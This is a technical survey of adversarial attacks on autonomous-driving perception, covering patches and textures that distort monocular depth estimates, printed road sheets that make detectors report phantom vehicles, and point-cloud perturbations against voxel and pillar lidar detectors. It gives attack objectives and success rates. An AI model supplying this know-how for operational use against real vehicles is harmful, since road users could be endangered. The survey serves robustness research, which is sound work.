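Physical attacks on distance estimation have mostly targeted networks that output a depth for every pixel. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020) developed an early attack of this kind using printed patterns. They chose a false depth of 3 m or 150 m and adjusted the pattern to minimize the difference between that depth and the network's estimate for the pixels the pattern covered.

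A pattern that works digitally can fail when printed, because the printer changes its colours and it appears to the camera at a different size, angle and brightness. Yamanaka and colleagues used expectation over transformation, which varies these conditions at random during optimization so that the pattern works on average across them. They also penalized colours that printers can't reproduce and sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera records poorly. The printed patterns fooled one network in real scenes but had only a limited effect on a second, more complex one, and the errors stayed close to the pattern.

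In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024), Zhao, Li and colleagues extended the effect to the whole car. Their patch covers a ninth of the car, but their loss penalizes correct depth estimates more heavily outside the patch than inside it. On Monodepth2, a widely used depth network, the patch caused an average error of 19.2 m in their main test, or 18 m according to their abstract. The patch of Yamanaka and colleagues, which they designed for other networks, caused an average error of 1.5 m in the same test. Optimizing the shape and position of the patch raised the error from 16.5 to 19.2 m, but the choice between a rectangle, another quadrilateral and a circle made almost no difference.

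Averaging the distance error in metres makes attacks that push a car away look stronger than attacks that bring it closer. In one example, the network placed an unaltered car at 6.8 m, and an attack to bring it closer moved it to 5.1 m, an error of only 1.7 m. No such attack on this car could cause an error above 6.8 m, because the estimated distance can't fall below zero, but it may still trigger the brakes.

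Zhao and colleagues measured errors above 7 m with printed patches on a car 7 m from the camera. They report that strong light washes out the pattern and that rain, snow and poor visibility also weaken the attack.

A flat patch is visible only from some directions, so in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) covered the entire vehicle with a repeating texture. Their attack, 3D2Fool, uses a loss that pushes the inverse of the estimated depth towards zero for every pixel of the vehicle, which is equivalent to pushing the estimated depth towards infinity. They compared four depth networks in a driving simulator.

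| Depth network | Mean error, normal car | Mean error, random colours | Mean error, 3D2Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 1.3 m | 3.1 m | 12.8 m |
| Depthhints | 1.1 m | 2.8 m | 10.3 m |
| Manydepth | 0.8 m | 1.1 m | 6.8 m |
| Robustdepth | 0.1 m | 0.2 m | 2.2 m |

Zheng and colleagues attribute Robustdepth's resistance to its training on simulated bad weather. Even on Monodepth2, only about half of the vehicle's pixels were wrong by more than 10 m, so on average the car didn't vanish completely. The error exceeded 20 m from some viewing angles and generally declined when the camera was more than 9 m away. Sun and rain reduced the error by less than 4%, much less than for an older patch. Fog increased it because Monodepth2 already performs worse in fog.

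The physical test used a 1:24 model of a Tesla and 300 phone photographs. The mean error was 10.2 m outdoors and 10.7 m indoors, which shows that the effect persists after printing and with a real camera. But the model is only about 20 cm long, and the test doesn't reproduce the distances, dirt and reflections that affect a full-size car on a road.

### When a wrong depth map produces a wrong box

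Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested a 3D detector, so an 18 m depth error may not shift a detector's box by 18 m. The effect depends on how the detector obtains depth.

Attacks on depth estimation directly affect a pseudo-lidar detector, because it builds its points from the depth map. If an attack changes the estimated depth of a whole car from 7 to 14 m, every point moves out along its line of sight, and a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall becomes a cluster 3.6 m wide and 3 m tall. The detector may reject this cluster instead of reporting a car at 14 m. If only half of the pixels change, the points split into two incomplete groups. In both cases the true position loses points, and the detector may miss the car.

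The same geometry explains why Zhao and colleagues could not move a car sideways. They suggest that a camouflage texture might succeed, but a depth map contains no sideways position, so changing the depth only moves the car along its line of sight.

The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an experiment that linked errors in depth estimation to errors in 3D detection. A patch by Cheng and colleagues caused a mean depth error of more than 6 m and succeeded in 93% of attempts against 3D detection that used the depth estimates.

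CaDDN, BEVDet and BEVDepth estimate depth inside the detector. An attacker can target that estimate, but a pattern made for Monodepth2 won't necessarily affect it. SMOKE, GUPNet and MonoFlex don't use a depth map. A strange texture might still disturb their estimates of a car's size or outline, but an error measured on Monodepth2 doesn't show by how much.

### Phantom vehicles from pictures on the road

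The physical attacks so far alter a detector's output for a real car. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) instead made detectors report a vehicle where there was only a printed sheet on the road. Their attack, AdvRoad, needs no access to another vehicle, and its sheets resemble the road surface so that drivers are less likely to notice them.

In this attack, the sheet lies on the road where the phantom should appear, so the ground-contact cue already points to the right distance and the attacker doesn't have to falsify the depth cues. The pattern only needs enough of a vehicle's visual features for the detector to place a box there. An ordinary picture of a car on the sheet was enough to produce a phantom in 6% to 45% of attempts, depending on the detector. Similarly, Van Dijk and de Croon found that a dark shadow made a depth network register a fridge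 on the road.

AdvRoad uses a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. Its training objective has two parts:

L = L_style + λ · L_phantom

The first part is low when a second network can't distinguish the pattern from real road surfaces, of which the researchers collected over 2,000 image samples. For the second part, they use the detector's own training loss with false labels, masking the real vehicles and labeling the sheet as a vehicle. The weight λ balances the two parts. In a second stage, they keep the generator fixed and search for the random numbers that give the best pattern for a particular scene.

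The digital tests used nuScenes images with 2 × 4 m sheets inserted 7 to 10 m in front of or behind the car. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported an object centred within 2 m of the sheet's centre.

| Detector | Success, ResNet50 image network | Success, Swin-Tiny image network |
|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 62.6% | 60.2% |
| BEVDet4D (also uses an earlier frame) | 49.1% | 39.1% |
| BEVFormer | 44.5% | 37.3% |

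Without a sheet, at most 1.5% of cases contained a phantom by the same rule. The 2 m tolerance is generous, but a phantom 2 m from its intended position can still make a car brake. With a tolerance of 0.5 m, the success rate fell to between 8% and 29%.

The figures also depend on tailoring the pattern to the scene. Without the second stage, success against the first BEVDet model was 23.4% instead of 62.6%. A roadside attacker could photograph a location beforehand but wouldn't have the exact image a passing car would record, so the success rate in practice may lie between the two.

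BEVFormer, which doesn't estimate depth explicitly, was harder to fool than BEVDet. This fits the conclusion of Xie and colleagues. But BEVDet4D also resisted the attack better than BEVDet, even though it estimates depth, so other design differences matter too. The gap between BEVDet and BEVFormer is smaller for AdvPoster, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers that isn't designed to look like a road. It succeeded in 91% of attempts against BEVDet and 83% against BEVFormer.

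Perspective limits the distance at which a pattern lying flat on the road can work. With a focal length of 720 pixels and a camera 1.5 m above the road, a sheet that extends from 7 to 11 m ahead covers 56 rows of the image. At 20 to 24 m, the same sheet covers only 9 rows, while a real car 1.5 m tall covers 54 at 20 m. In tests on KITTI images, AdvRoad worked best at 9 to 10 m and became weaker further away. Closer sheets could lie partly outside the image.

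For the physical test, Wang and colleagues trained their own detector for a front-facing camera and printed a sheet on banner fabric. Lighting affected the results most.

| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| Sunlight | 49.4% (170 of 344) |
| Partly covered sheet | 43.8% (92 of 210) |
| Wrinkled sheet | 40.2% (103 of 256) |
| Shade | 28.3% (78 of 276) |
| Indoors | 19.5% (57 of 292) |

The sheet therefore still works fairly well when it is wrinkled or partly covered, and even with some colour errors from printing. But the researchers had full access to the detector and had trained it for this camera and setting, so the test doesn't show that someone without that access could fool a commercial car.

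The short range also limits how long the phantom lasts. A car at 50 km/h goes from 10 m to 7 m from the sheet in about 0.2 seconds, or two frames at ten frames per second. Wang and colleagues note that a driving system would probably treat an object that appears in only one or two frames as noise. At 10 km/h, the same stretch takes just over a second, so slow traffic gives the attack more time.

AdvRoad's main advantage over AdvPoster, which uses a single pattern, is that it can produce many different sheets. After the researchers fine-tuned the detectors on images containing the attack patterns, AdvPoster succeeded in less than 2% of attempts, but AdvRoad still succeeded in about 20%. The evidence that drivers would overlook the sheets is weaker because it rests on LPIPS, a software measure of visual similarity, rather than on tests of whether drivers notice them.

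## Voxel and pillar networks for lidar

A lidar detector doesn't have to infer distance as a single-image detector does, but its data doesn't suit a standard convolutional network. Such a network slides a small filter over a regular grid, such as an image, while a point cloud is an unordered list of points with empty space between them. Some detectors process the points directly as a set or a graph (covered in a later section), but most first sort them into cells. *PointLAM* (2026) describes voxel methods as the mainstream, although it proposes a point-based detector.

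### One sweep through VoxelNet

Earlier grid detectors described the contents of each cell with hand-designed statistics. *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017) introduced a network that learns this description from data.

To find cars, VoxelNet keeps the points up to 70.4 m ahead, up to 40 m to either side and within a 4 m band of height. It divides this space into voxels 0.2 × 0.2 m on the ground and 0.4 m high, which gives 352 × 400 × 10 voxels, or about 1.4 million. Yan, Mao and Li (2018), in *SECOND*, used the same grid and counted only 5,000 to 8,000 occupied voxels in a KITTI frame, about half a percent of the total. The part of a frame that these detectors use has roughly 20,000 points, according to *From Voxel to Point* (2021), so an occupied voxel holds only about three points on average.

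VoxelNet keeps at most 35 points per voxel for cars and 45 for pedestrians and cyclists, choosing them at random when a voxel contains more. This saves computation and reduces the imbalance between crowded and sparse voxels. Since voxels average three points, the cap mostly affects surfaces close to the sensor.

Next, the network encodes the points in each voxel. Each point has coordinates x, y, z and a reflectance r. VoxelNet computes the mean position (vₓ, v_y, v_z) of the voxel's points and gives each point seven numbers:

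p̂ᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ, rᵢ, xᵢ − vₓ, yᵢ − v_y, zᵢ − v_z)

The offsets from the mean describe the shape of the surface inside the voxel. For example, points on a car door differ in height, while points on a flat bonnet hardly do. The encoding then proceeds as follows:

1. A fully connected layer turns each point's seven numbers into 16 features. It computes weighted sums, normalizes them and sets negative values to zero. Every point in every voxel goes through the same layer with the same weights.
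2. Max pooling takes the largest value of each feature among the points in the voxel.
3. The network appends these 16 maxima to each point's own 16 features. Each point now has 32 numbers, half about itself and half about its voxel.
4. A second layer of the same kind produces 64 features per point and appends their 64 maxima, which makes 128.
5. A last fully connected layer and another max pooling leave one list of 128 numbers for the whole voxel.

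Max pooling gives the same result in whatever order the points come, and works for any number of them. It also lets one point have a large effect. If three points have the features (0.2, 0.9), (0.5, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4), the pooled result is (0.5, 0.9). A fourth point with the features (2.0, 1.5) would replace both values.

Three layers of 3D convolution then combine each voxel with its neighbours and reduce the ten levels of height to two. VoxelNet stacks the 64 features from each of these two levels into 128 features per patch of ground. The result is a bird's-eye view that 2D convolutions can process like an image. A car has the same size in this view at any distance, unlike in a camera image.

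### Anchor boxes and duplicate removal

VoxelNet predicts boxes by correcting templates called anchors. For cars, each anchor is 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.56 m high, and every location has two, at right angles to each other. The output map has 200 × 176 locations, so there are 70,400 anchors. For each one, the detection head outputs a confidence score and seven corrections. Two of them are

Δx = (x_true − x_anchor)/d and Δl = log(l_true/l_anchor)

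where d is the diagonal of the anchor's base, 4.2 m. For a car that is 4.5 m long and 0.5 m further along the x axis than the anchor, the correct outputs are Δx = 0.12 and Δl = 0.14. The box can therefore be more precise than the grid.

During training, an anchor counts as a car if it overlaps a true box with an IoU above 0.6 in the bird's-eye view, or if it is the best match for that box. Below 0.45 it counts as background, and the training ignores anchors in between. Yan and colleagues found that each car produces only four to six positive anchors, so the background could dominate the training loss. SECOND, their detector, uses the focal loss to prevent this. Apart from a constant, it is

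L = −(1 − p)² · log p

where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. For a background anchor that the network classifies correctly with p = 0.99, the factor (1 − p)² is 0.0001, so easy cases contribute almost nothing.

SECOND also changed the loss for heading. VoxelNet penalizes the difference between the predicted and true angles, so a box that points backwards gets a large penalty even though it covers the same space as the true box. SECOND uses the sine of the difference, which is zero for a half turn, and a separate classifier predicts which end is the front.

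Several anchors usually produce boxes for the same car, so the last step, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) sets the overlap limit at an IoU of 0.5. The procedure compares only scores and overlaps, so it can delete the correct box and keep a misplaced one with a higher score.

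### Sparse convolution

VoxelNet encodes only the occupied voxels, but its 3D convolutions run over the full grid. For every cell p, a convolution computes

y(p) = Σₖ Wₖ · x(p + k)

where x holds the input features, k runs over the offsets to the cell itself and its neighbours (27 positions for a 3 × 3 × 3 filter), and Wₖ is the matrix of weights for that offset. Since 99.5% of the cells are empty, most of these products are zero.

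SECOND skips empty cells. For each kernel offset k, it lists the pairs of occupied input cells and output cells that the offset connects. It then gathers the input features, multiplies them by the offset's weight matrix Wₖ, and adds the results to the outputs. Building this list had been slow, so SECOND introduced a way to do it on the graphics card.

Ordinary sparse convolution computes an output wherever at least one input is occupied. One occupied voxel therefore becomes 27 after one layer and 125 after two, and the grid soon fills up. Submanifold convolution avoids this by computing outputs only at cells that were already occupied, but features then can't cross a gap wider than the filter, such as the space between two clusters of points on the same car. SECOND alternates several submanifold layers with one ordinary sparse layer that reduces the height, then fills in the empty cells for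 the 2D convolutions.

One sparse layer with 64 features ran about 66 times as fast as a dense one. SECOND as a whole gained less speed, taking 0.05 seconds per frame compared with VoxelNet's 0.23, because its later 2D layers are still dense. AP for cars of moderate difficulty also rose from 65.1% to 73.7%. Sparse convolution only skips unnecessary computation, so this gain probably comes from the other changes, including the new training method described below. *NV3D* (2025) calls SECOND's 3D network a core of modern voxel detectors.

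### What pillars lose and gain

PointPillars removes the vertical divisions from the voxel grid, leaving pillars that measure 0.16 × 0.16 m and span the full height of the scene. Its encoder is a shorter version of VoxelNet's. Each point gets nine numbers, VoxelNet's seven plus the two horizontal offsets from the pillar's centre. One shared layer turns these into 64 features, and max pooling combines the points in each pillar into a single list of 64 features. The network keeps at most 12,000 pillars and 100 points per pillar, sampling at random if there are more. A KITTI frame has 6,000 to 9,000 occupied pillars, so neither limit usually matters much.

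The encoder still receives the height of each point, but the later layers can't treat different heights separately. If a car is parked under a tree, the points on its roof and on the branches above may fall in the same pillar, and the 64 pooled features have to describe both.

Using pillars, which don't divide the height, instead of voxels reduces accuracy little. Lang and colleagues swapped encoders inside an otherwise identical network and measured the mAP of bird's-eye-view boxes on KITTI's validation data. With 0.16 m cells, VoxelNet's encoder scored 74.4% and the pillar encoder 73.7%. With 0.28 m cells, the scores were 71.9% and 72.0%. Hand-written encoders scored between 65.6% and 67.6% at that size, so learning the features affects accuracy more than dividing the height does.

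Pillars make a detector faster because it needs only 2D convolutions. The encoder in PointPillars takes 1.3 milliseconds, compared with 190 for VoxelNet's and 48 for the one in SECOND's public code. The whole detector runs at 62 frames per second, three times as fast as SECOND. Part of this advantage comes from NVIDIA software that optimizes networks for its graphics cards. Without it, PointPillars runs at 42 frames per second. Smaller layers, which didn't reduce accuracy, saved another 11 milliseconds.

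KITTI also makes lidar detectors look faster than they are on a car, because the standard test uses only the points visible in the front camera image, about a tenth of the full sweep. On complete Waymo sweeps, Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl (2020) measured 71 milliseconds with voxels and 56 with pillars in *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking*, a much smaller difference. Chandorkar and colleagues point out another practical advantage of pillars, which is that they do not need sparse convolution. Sparse convolution is awkward to run on a car's computer because it accesses memory irregularly and is hard to convert to low-precision arithmetic.

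### Heatmaps of object centres

CenterPoint, by Yin and colleagues, can use either a voxel or a pillar grid. It replaces the anchors with a heatmap of object centres for each class, like SMOKE's but in the bird's-eye view. In training, the target is a small Gaussian bump around each true centre, at least two cells in radius, so that nearby cells also contribute to learning. At each peak, the detector outputs a correction to the centre's position, the height above ground, the three dimensions, the sine and cosine of the heading and, if it also uses the previous frame, the velocity.

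The researchers argued that anchors fit turned vehicles poorly because they come in only two orientations. They compared the two heads on Waymo's validation data using APH, the version of AP that also accounts for heading.

| Grid and class | Anchors | Centres |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels, vehicles | 66.1% | 66.5% |
| Pillars, vehicles | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| Voxels, pedestrians | 54.4% | 62.7% |
| Pillars, pedestrians | 50.8% | 57.4% |

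The benefit is large for pedestrians but small for vehicles. APH rose from 45.4% to 51.6% for vehicles turned by 30 to 45 degrees relative to the sensor's axes, but fell from 47.7% to 46.4% for those turned by 15 to 30 degrees, so the argument about orientation is only partly right for vehicles. Both heads score above 67% on the 81% of vehicles turned by less than 15 degrees.

The table also shows that, with the centre head, voxels and pillars work equally well for detecting vehicles, even though the voxels were 0.1 m wide and the pillars 0.32 m. Pillars of this size reduce pedestrian detection accuracy more because a person often fits inside one pillar.

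A lidar often sees the side of a car but not its centre, so the features at the centre may not be enough to place the box. CenterPoint therefore has a second stage that also reads the features at the middle of the four sides of the predicted box. It corrects the box and estimates a second score, for which the training target is

I = min(1, max(0, 2 · IoU − 0.5))

A box with an IoU of 0.75 or more should get a second-stage score of 1, and one with 0.25 or less should get 0. The final confidence is the square root of the product of the heatmap score and the second-stage score, so scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give a confidence of 0.6. For vehicles, the second stage raised APH from 66.5% to 68.3% with voxels and from 66.5% to 67.5% with pillars, and took 6 to 7 milliseconds. It didn't help on nuScenes, possibly because nuScenes frames contain far fewer points.

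CenterPoint's head is now in wide use in autonomous driving, according to *Lightweight 3D Object Detection via Mamba-Based Knowledge Distillation* (2026).

### Transformer heads

A transformer head refines object queries, like those in DETR3D, through attention. Each query takes a weighted average of features, and the network computes the weights from the query and the features. These features can come from the bird's-eye view and from other queries.

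*Li3DeTr* (Erabati and Araujo, 2022) uses queries learned during training. Its training loss matches each true object to exactly one prediction and penalises a second box on the same car, so the network learns not to output duplicates and needs no suppression step. *CenterFormer* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) instead takes its queries from the peaks of a centre heatmap, which makes the transformer easier to train.

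Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *FocalFormer3D*, extended the heatmap approach to find objects that detectors tend to miss, for example because something partly hides them. Their network works in stages:

1. It selects the highest-scoring locations in the first heatmap as candidates.
2. It sets these locations to zero in the next heatmap, so that they can't be selected again. For large objects such as cars, it masks a block of 3 × 3 cells.
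3. It selects new candidates from what remains. In training, the targets for this stage are only the objects that earlier stages missed.
4. It collects the candidates from all stages, reads a 7 × 7 grid of features inside each provisional box, and uses attention to correct the boxes and give them new scores.

The later heatmaps add both real objects and false ones to the candidates, and the last step has to remove the false ones. On nuScenes, FocalFormer3D reached 70.5% mAP, compared with 60.3% for CenterPoint in the same table. Car AP rose only from 85.2% to 87.8%. Most of the improvement was in classes where detectors had been weak, such as construction vehicles and bicycles.

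### PV-RCNN and newer ways to process the grid

Pooling the points in a cell loses their exact positions. *PV-RCNN* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2019) combined voxels with individual points to recover some of this detail. A voxel network with anchors first proposes boxes. The detector then selects 2,048 points spread across the scene, called keypoints, and gathers features for each one from the voxels around it. Finally, it gathers features from nearby keypoints at a grid of positions inside each proposed box and uses them to correct the box.

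Only a few of PV-RCNN's keypoints lie near objects, according to *From Voxel to Point*. A later version, PV-RCNN++, samples keypoints around the proposed boxes and combines features with less computation, which makes it about three times faster, according to *Collective PV-RCNN* (2023).

The survey *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) concludes that point-voxel hybrids such as PV-RCNN are more accurate than pure voxel detectors but slower. Other results cast doubt on the accuracy advantage. Like PV-RCNN, Voxel R-CNN has a second stage, but it takes the features for each box directly from the voxels. In the comparison in *Focal Sparse Convolutional Networks for 3D Object Detection* (2022), it scored 84.5% for cars of moderate difficulty, against 83.7% for PV-RCNN. When Yin and colleagues added PV-RCNN's method of collecting voxel features to CenterPoint, the APH for vehicles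 stayed at 68.3% while the run time rose from 77 to 98 milliseconds. The second stage seems to be more useful than the individual points.

SECOND and CenterPoint fill in the empty cells before they predict boxes, and doubling the map's range in every direction quadruples the number of cells. *VoxelNeXt* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) skips the filling step and predicts boxes directly from the occupied voxels. It uses no anchors or centres and doesn't need duplicate suppression.

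*DSVT* (2023) replaces the convolutions with attention between voxels. Full attention over 8,000 voxels would take 64 million comparisons, so the network divides the area into windows and the voxels in each window into sets of equal size. Sets of 40, for example, reduce this to 320,000. *UniTR* (2023) explains that DSVT sorts the voxels along one horizontal axis in one layer and along the other in the next. This changes the sets, which lets information spread across the window. DSVT then projects the voxel features into a bird's-eye view, which can feed any of the heads described above.

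### Ground-truth sampling

A single training frame contains few labelled objects, which slows learning. Yan and colleagues therefore introduced ground-truth sampling with SECOND. They stored the points inside every labelled box in the training data, along with the labels. During training, they pasted randomly chosen objects from this collection into other frames and removed any that collided with an object already there.

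Lang and colleagues added 15 cars and 8 cyclists to each frame when training PointPillars. They estimate that this method raises mAP by around 3 points, more than the difference between voxel and pillar encoders in their tests. The method is still common, and the supplement to *FocalFormer3D* (2023) describes using it in all but the last five epochs (passes through the training data).

The pasted scenes are physically unrealistic. A real car blocks the laser and leaves a shadow with no points behind it, but SECOND's procedure adds the car's points without deleting the points the car would have hidden. The training data therefore contains many clusters labeled "car" with road or wall points directly behind them. Some researchers suspect that this makes detectors more likely to report phantom vehicles, which a later section discusses.

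### The main designs compared

The table gives AP for cars or vehicles. The KITTI scores are for moderate difficulty on the test set and were computed before KITTI switched to 40 recall levels. The nuScenes scores are also from the test set but use the distance between centres instead of IoU. The Waymo scores come from the validation set and cover vehicles with more than five lidar points.

| Detector | Representation | What it discards | Head | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo |
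|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNet (2017) | Voxels | Points beyond 35 per voxel | Anchors | 65.1% | – | – |
| SECOND (2018) | Voxels, sparse | Points beyond 35 per voxel | Anchors | 73.7% | – | – |
| PointPillars (2018) | Pillars | Vertical cells, points beyond 100 per pillar | Anchors | 75.0% | 68.4% | 56.6% |
| PV-RCNN (2019) | Voxels and keypoints | All but 2,048 points when correcting boxes | Anchors, second stage | – | – | 74.4% |
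| CenterPoint (2020) | Voxels | All but five positions per box when correcting boxes | Centre heatmap, second stage | – | 85.2% | 76.7% |
| FocalFormer3D (2023) | Voxels | Locations outside the top candidates | Several heatmaps, transformer | – | 87.8% | – |

PointPillars' low Waymo score is weak evidence against pillars, since CenterPoint with pillars reaches 76.1% on the same data. FocalFormer3D's score is from 2023, but Chandorkar and colleagues still named it in July 2026 as an example of the transformer heads that perform best on nuScenes and Waymo.

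## Attacks that move, add or drop points in a voxel grid

After its first step, a voxel or pillar detector works only with the features of each cell. An attacker who changes points can therefore affect the output only by changing those features or the set of occupied cells. The cell size and the point's position determine which of these a small movement changes.

### What a shift of 5 cm does

Suppose a lidar point lies at x = 10.17 m and an attacker moves it 5 cm further away, to 10.22 m. In a grid with 0.10 m cells, the point moves from the cell spanning 10.10 to 10.20 m into the next one. In a grid with 0.16 m cells, it stays in the cell spanning 10.08 to 10.24 m. For a point at a random position, the chance of crossing a boundary is the shift divided by the cell width, which is 5/10 = 50% for the finer grid and 5/16 ≈ 31% for the coarser one. A vertical shift can also move a point into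 another voxel, but not into another pillar.

Moving a point within its voxel changes that voxel's features a little, while moving it across a boundary takes a point from one voxel and adds it to another. Occupied voxels hold only about three points on average even in VoxelNet's coarse grid, so a crossing can easily empty one voxel and put a point in another that was empty. Because sparse convolution skips empty voxels, this changes where the later layers have features.

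### Why the grid misleads gradient attacks

To find a point's cell number, the software divides its coordinate by the cell width and rounds down. The result stays constant inside a cell and jumps at the boundary, so its gradient is zero inside the cell and undefined at the boundary. The gradient therefore doesn't show what would happen if the point crossed into another cell. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) named this as one of the main obstacles to using image attacks on lidar detectors.

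The features inside a cell have a gradient. Many voxel detectors average the coordinates of the points in each cell. Each of the N points in a cell contributes 1/N of the average, so they all get the same gradient and the attack pushes them in the same direction.

PointPillars uses max pooling instead, so the gradient of each feature reaches only the point with the largest value. Moving any other point has no effect until its value becomes the largest. Max pooling is also more sensitive to added points. If ten points in a cell all have a value of 0.5 for some feature and an attacker adds one with a value of 2.0, the average rises to 0.64 but the maximum rises to 2.0. Deleting a point changes the maximum only if that point had the largest value.

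Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, measured how much the grid interferes with gradient attacks. They used PGD to move each point in KITTI scenes by up to 10 cm and reported the share of clean mAP that the SECOND detector kept. SECOND kept 98.6% when they changed the feature values but left every point assigned to its old cell, and 93.8% when they reassigned the moved points to cells, as a real detector would. With a limit of 7 cm, it did slightly better than on clean data, at 103.2%.

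The attack worked much better when Zhang and colleagues reversed every movement, so that the points went in the direction that should have helped the detector according to the gradient. SECOND then kept only 70.8%. Its voxels were 5 cm wide, so most points that moved 10 cm ended up in a different cell, where the gradient no longer applied. With voxels 20 cm wide, the original direction lowered the score to 89.6% and the reversed direction raised it to 101.8%, as expected. They found the reversal by trial and do not explain why it does so much damage in a fine grid.

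A detector that survives a gradient attack may therefore still be fragile. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the point movements on PointRCNN, which has no voxel grid, and applied them to SECOND, SECOND kept only 49.8% of its mAP, less than it kept when the attack used its own gradients.

Another way around the problem is to replace the jump with a smooth curve while calculating the attack. Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *SlowLiDAR*, did this for detectors whose grid records only whether each cell is occupied. Deciding whether a point is inside a cell requires the sign of a number z, and they approximated it as

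sign(z) ≈ tanh(k · arctanh(z))

With k = 1 this is z. With k = 3, a z of 0.5 becomes 0.93, and larger values of k bring the curve closer to a step. A large k is more accurate but makes the gradients less stable, so the attacker has to balance the two.

### Eight detectors on KITTI

Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks on eight detectors. The first moved existing points. The second deleted the 2% of points with the largest gradients, in ten rounds, recalculating the gradients each time. The third added 164 points near the most influential ones, then moved the added points by up to 30 cm to do the most damage. The table shows the percentage of clean mAP that each detector kept.

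| Detector | Representation | Points moved | Points dropped | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel R-CNN | Voxels | 80.2% | 64.8% | 91.5% |
| Part-A² | Voxels | 75.1% | 64.5% | 92.6% |
| SECOND | Voxels | 70.8% | 67.9% | 85.5% |
| PDV | Voxels | 61.6% | 48.1% | 64.1% |
| PV-RCNN | Voxels and points | 49.8% | 63.2% | 90.6% |
| 3DSSD | Points | 19.1% | 57.8% | 68.3% |
| PointRCNN | Points | 14.4% | 68.5% | 72.9% |
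| PointPillars | Pillars | 7.3% | 65.1% | 89.8% |

The detectors differ far more in their robustness to moved points than to dropped points. The voxel detectors appear most robust, but Zhang and colleagues caution against that conclusion because the grid weakens the attack used to test them. PDV appears more vulnerable than the other voxel detectors when points are added or dropped. It uses the number of points in a proposed box to adjust the confidence score, so an attacker can influence the score by changing that number.

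PointPillars did worst when points moved. The researchers changed one part of it at a time and found that the cause was the set of numbers used to describe each point. With only coordinates and reflectance, PointPillars kept 64.3% of its mAP. Adding each point's offset from the mean of the pillar's points lowered this to 25.2%, and adding the offset from the pillar's centre instead lowered it to 11.6%. The standard version, with both offsets, kept 7.3%. Changing the pillar width had no consistent effect, and PointPillars kept between 1.8% and 7.5% with widths from 0.08 to 0.20 m.

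A likely reason is that the offsets are small. In a pillar 16 cm wide, a point is at most 8 cm from the centre along each axis, so a 10 cm shift can reverse its offset while hardly changing a coordinate of 40 m.

### Four detectors and five attacks on nuScenes and Waymo

Chandorkar and colleagues compared PointPillars and CenterPoint with the more recent FocalFormer3D and PillarNeSt to find out whether newer detectors are more robust. PillarNeSt combines pillars, a centre-heatmap head and a large 2D network pre-trained on images.

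Three of their attacks are versions of one method, which moves, adds or drops points to lower the square root of the class probability times an IoU score. A fourth weakens the intermediate features of the network that contribute most to detection and strengthens those that contribute little. All four require access to the network. The fifth is the black-box search that Chen, Liao and colleagues introduced in *LiDAttack* (2024). The table shows how much of its clean AP each detector lost for cars on nuScenes.

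| Detector | Moved | Added | Dropped | Features | LiDAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (voxels) | 65.5% | 3.9% | 15.1% | 16.6% | −0.1% |
| FocalFormer3D (voxels) | 38.9% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 17.5% | 0.3% |
| PillarNeSt (pillars) | 20.2% | 32.2% | 24.6% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| PointPillars (pillars) | 10.0% | 85.4% | 25.9% | 8.6% | 0.0% |

Moving points hurt the voxel detectors most, and adding points hurt the pillar detectors most. The gap between voxel and pillar detectors when points were moved was even larger on Waymo, where CenterPoint lost 91.0% of its AP for cars and FocalFormer3D lost 88.5%, but PillarNeSt lost only 18.6% and PointPillars 9.4%. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were generally easier to attack than cars. On nuScenes, moving points made both voxel detectors lose more than 80% of their AP for these classes.

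The results for added points fit how pillars work. An extra point at any height above a patch of ground falls into the same pillar as the car's own points, and max pooling can then replace their features with its own. PillarNeSt combines max pooling with average pooling, which may be why it lost much less AP than PointPillars.

However, four detectors aren't enough to separate the effect of the cells from that of the head. Only PointPillars has anchors, and only FocalFormer3D has a transformer. The best comparison is between PillarNeSt and CenterPoint, which have the same type of head. It supports the idea that the cells matter, since CenterPoint lost three times as much AP as PillarNeSt when points moved, while PillarNeSt lost eight times as much as CenterPoint when points were added. But the two also differ in the network between the cells and the head. The evidence is weaker still for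 Chandorkar and colleagues' conclusion that detectors without anchors have poor robustness, since PillarNeSt has no anchors and lost only 20.2% when points moved.

The choice of attacks also favours the observed pattern. To be fair to all four detectors, the researchers included at least one attack they expected to work well against each: adding points against pillars, moving points against voxels, and dropping points against centre heatmaps. The first two expectations were right, but the third was wrong, because dropping points degraded CenterPoint less than any other detector.

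The attacks mostly made detectors miss real objects rather than report phantom ones. FocalFormer3D missed many objects when attacks moved points, even though it uses several heatmaps to find objects that other detectors miss. Chandorkar and colleagues suggest that its attention layers spread the disturbance from distant points to the features of real objects, but they did not test this by removing those layers.

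For objects that the detectors still found, the attacks harmed heading estimates most, and AP on nuScenes doesn't measure heading. When points were removed, FocalFormer3D made relatively few wrong predictions, but its boxes were badly rotated. By contrast, the attack on intermediate features made the two voxel detectors miss many objects, but they placed the remaining boxes fairly accurately.

The researchers also compared objects at distances of under 20 m, 20 to 35 m, and 35 to 50 m. Near objects usually withstood attacks better, but distance made little difference when the attack moved points or targeted features. A near car has many more points, which can compensate for some missing or false ones but don't help if all of them move.

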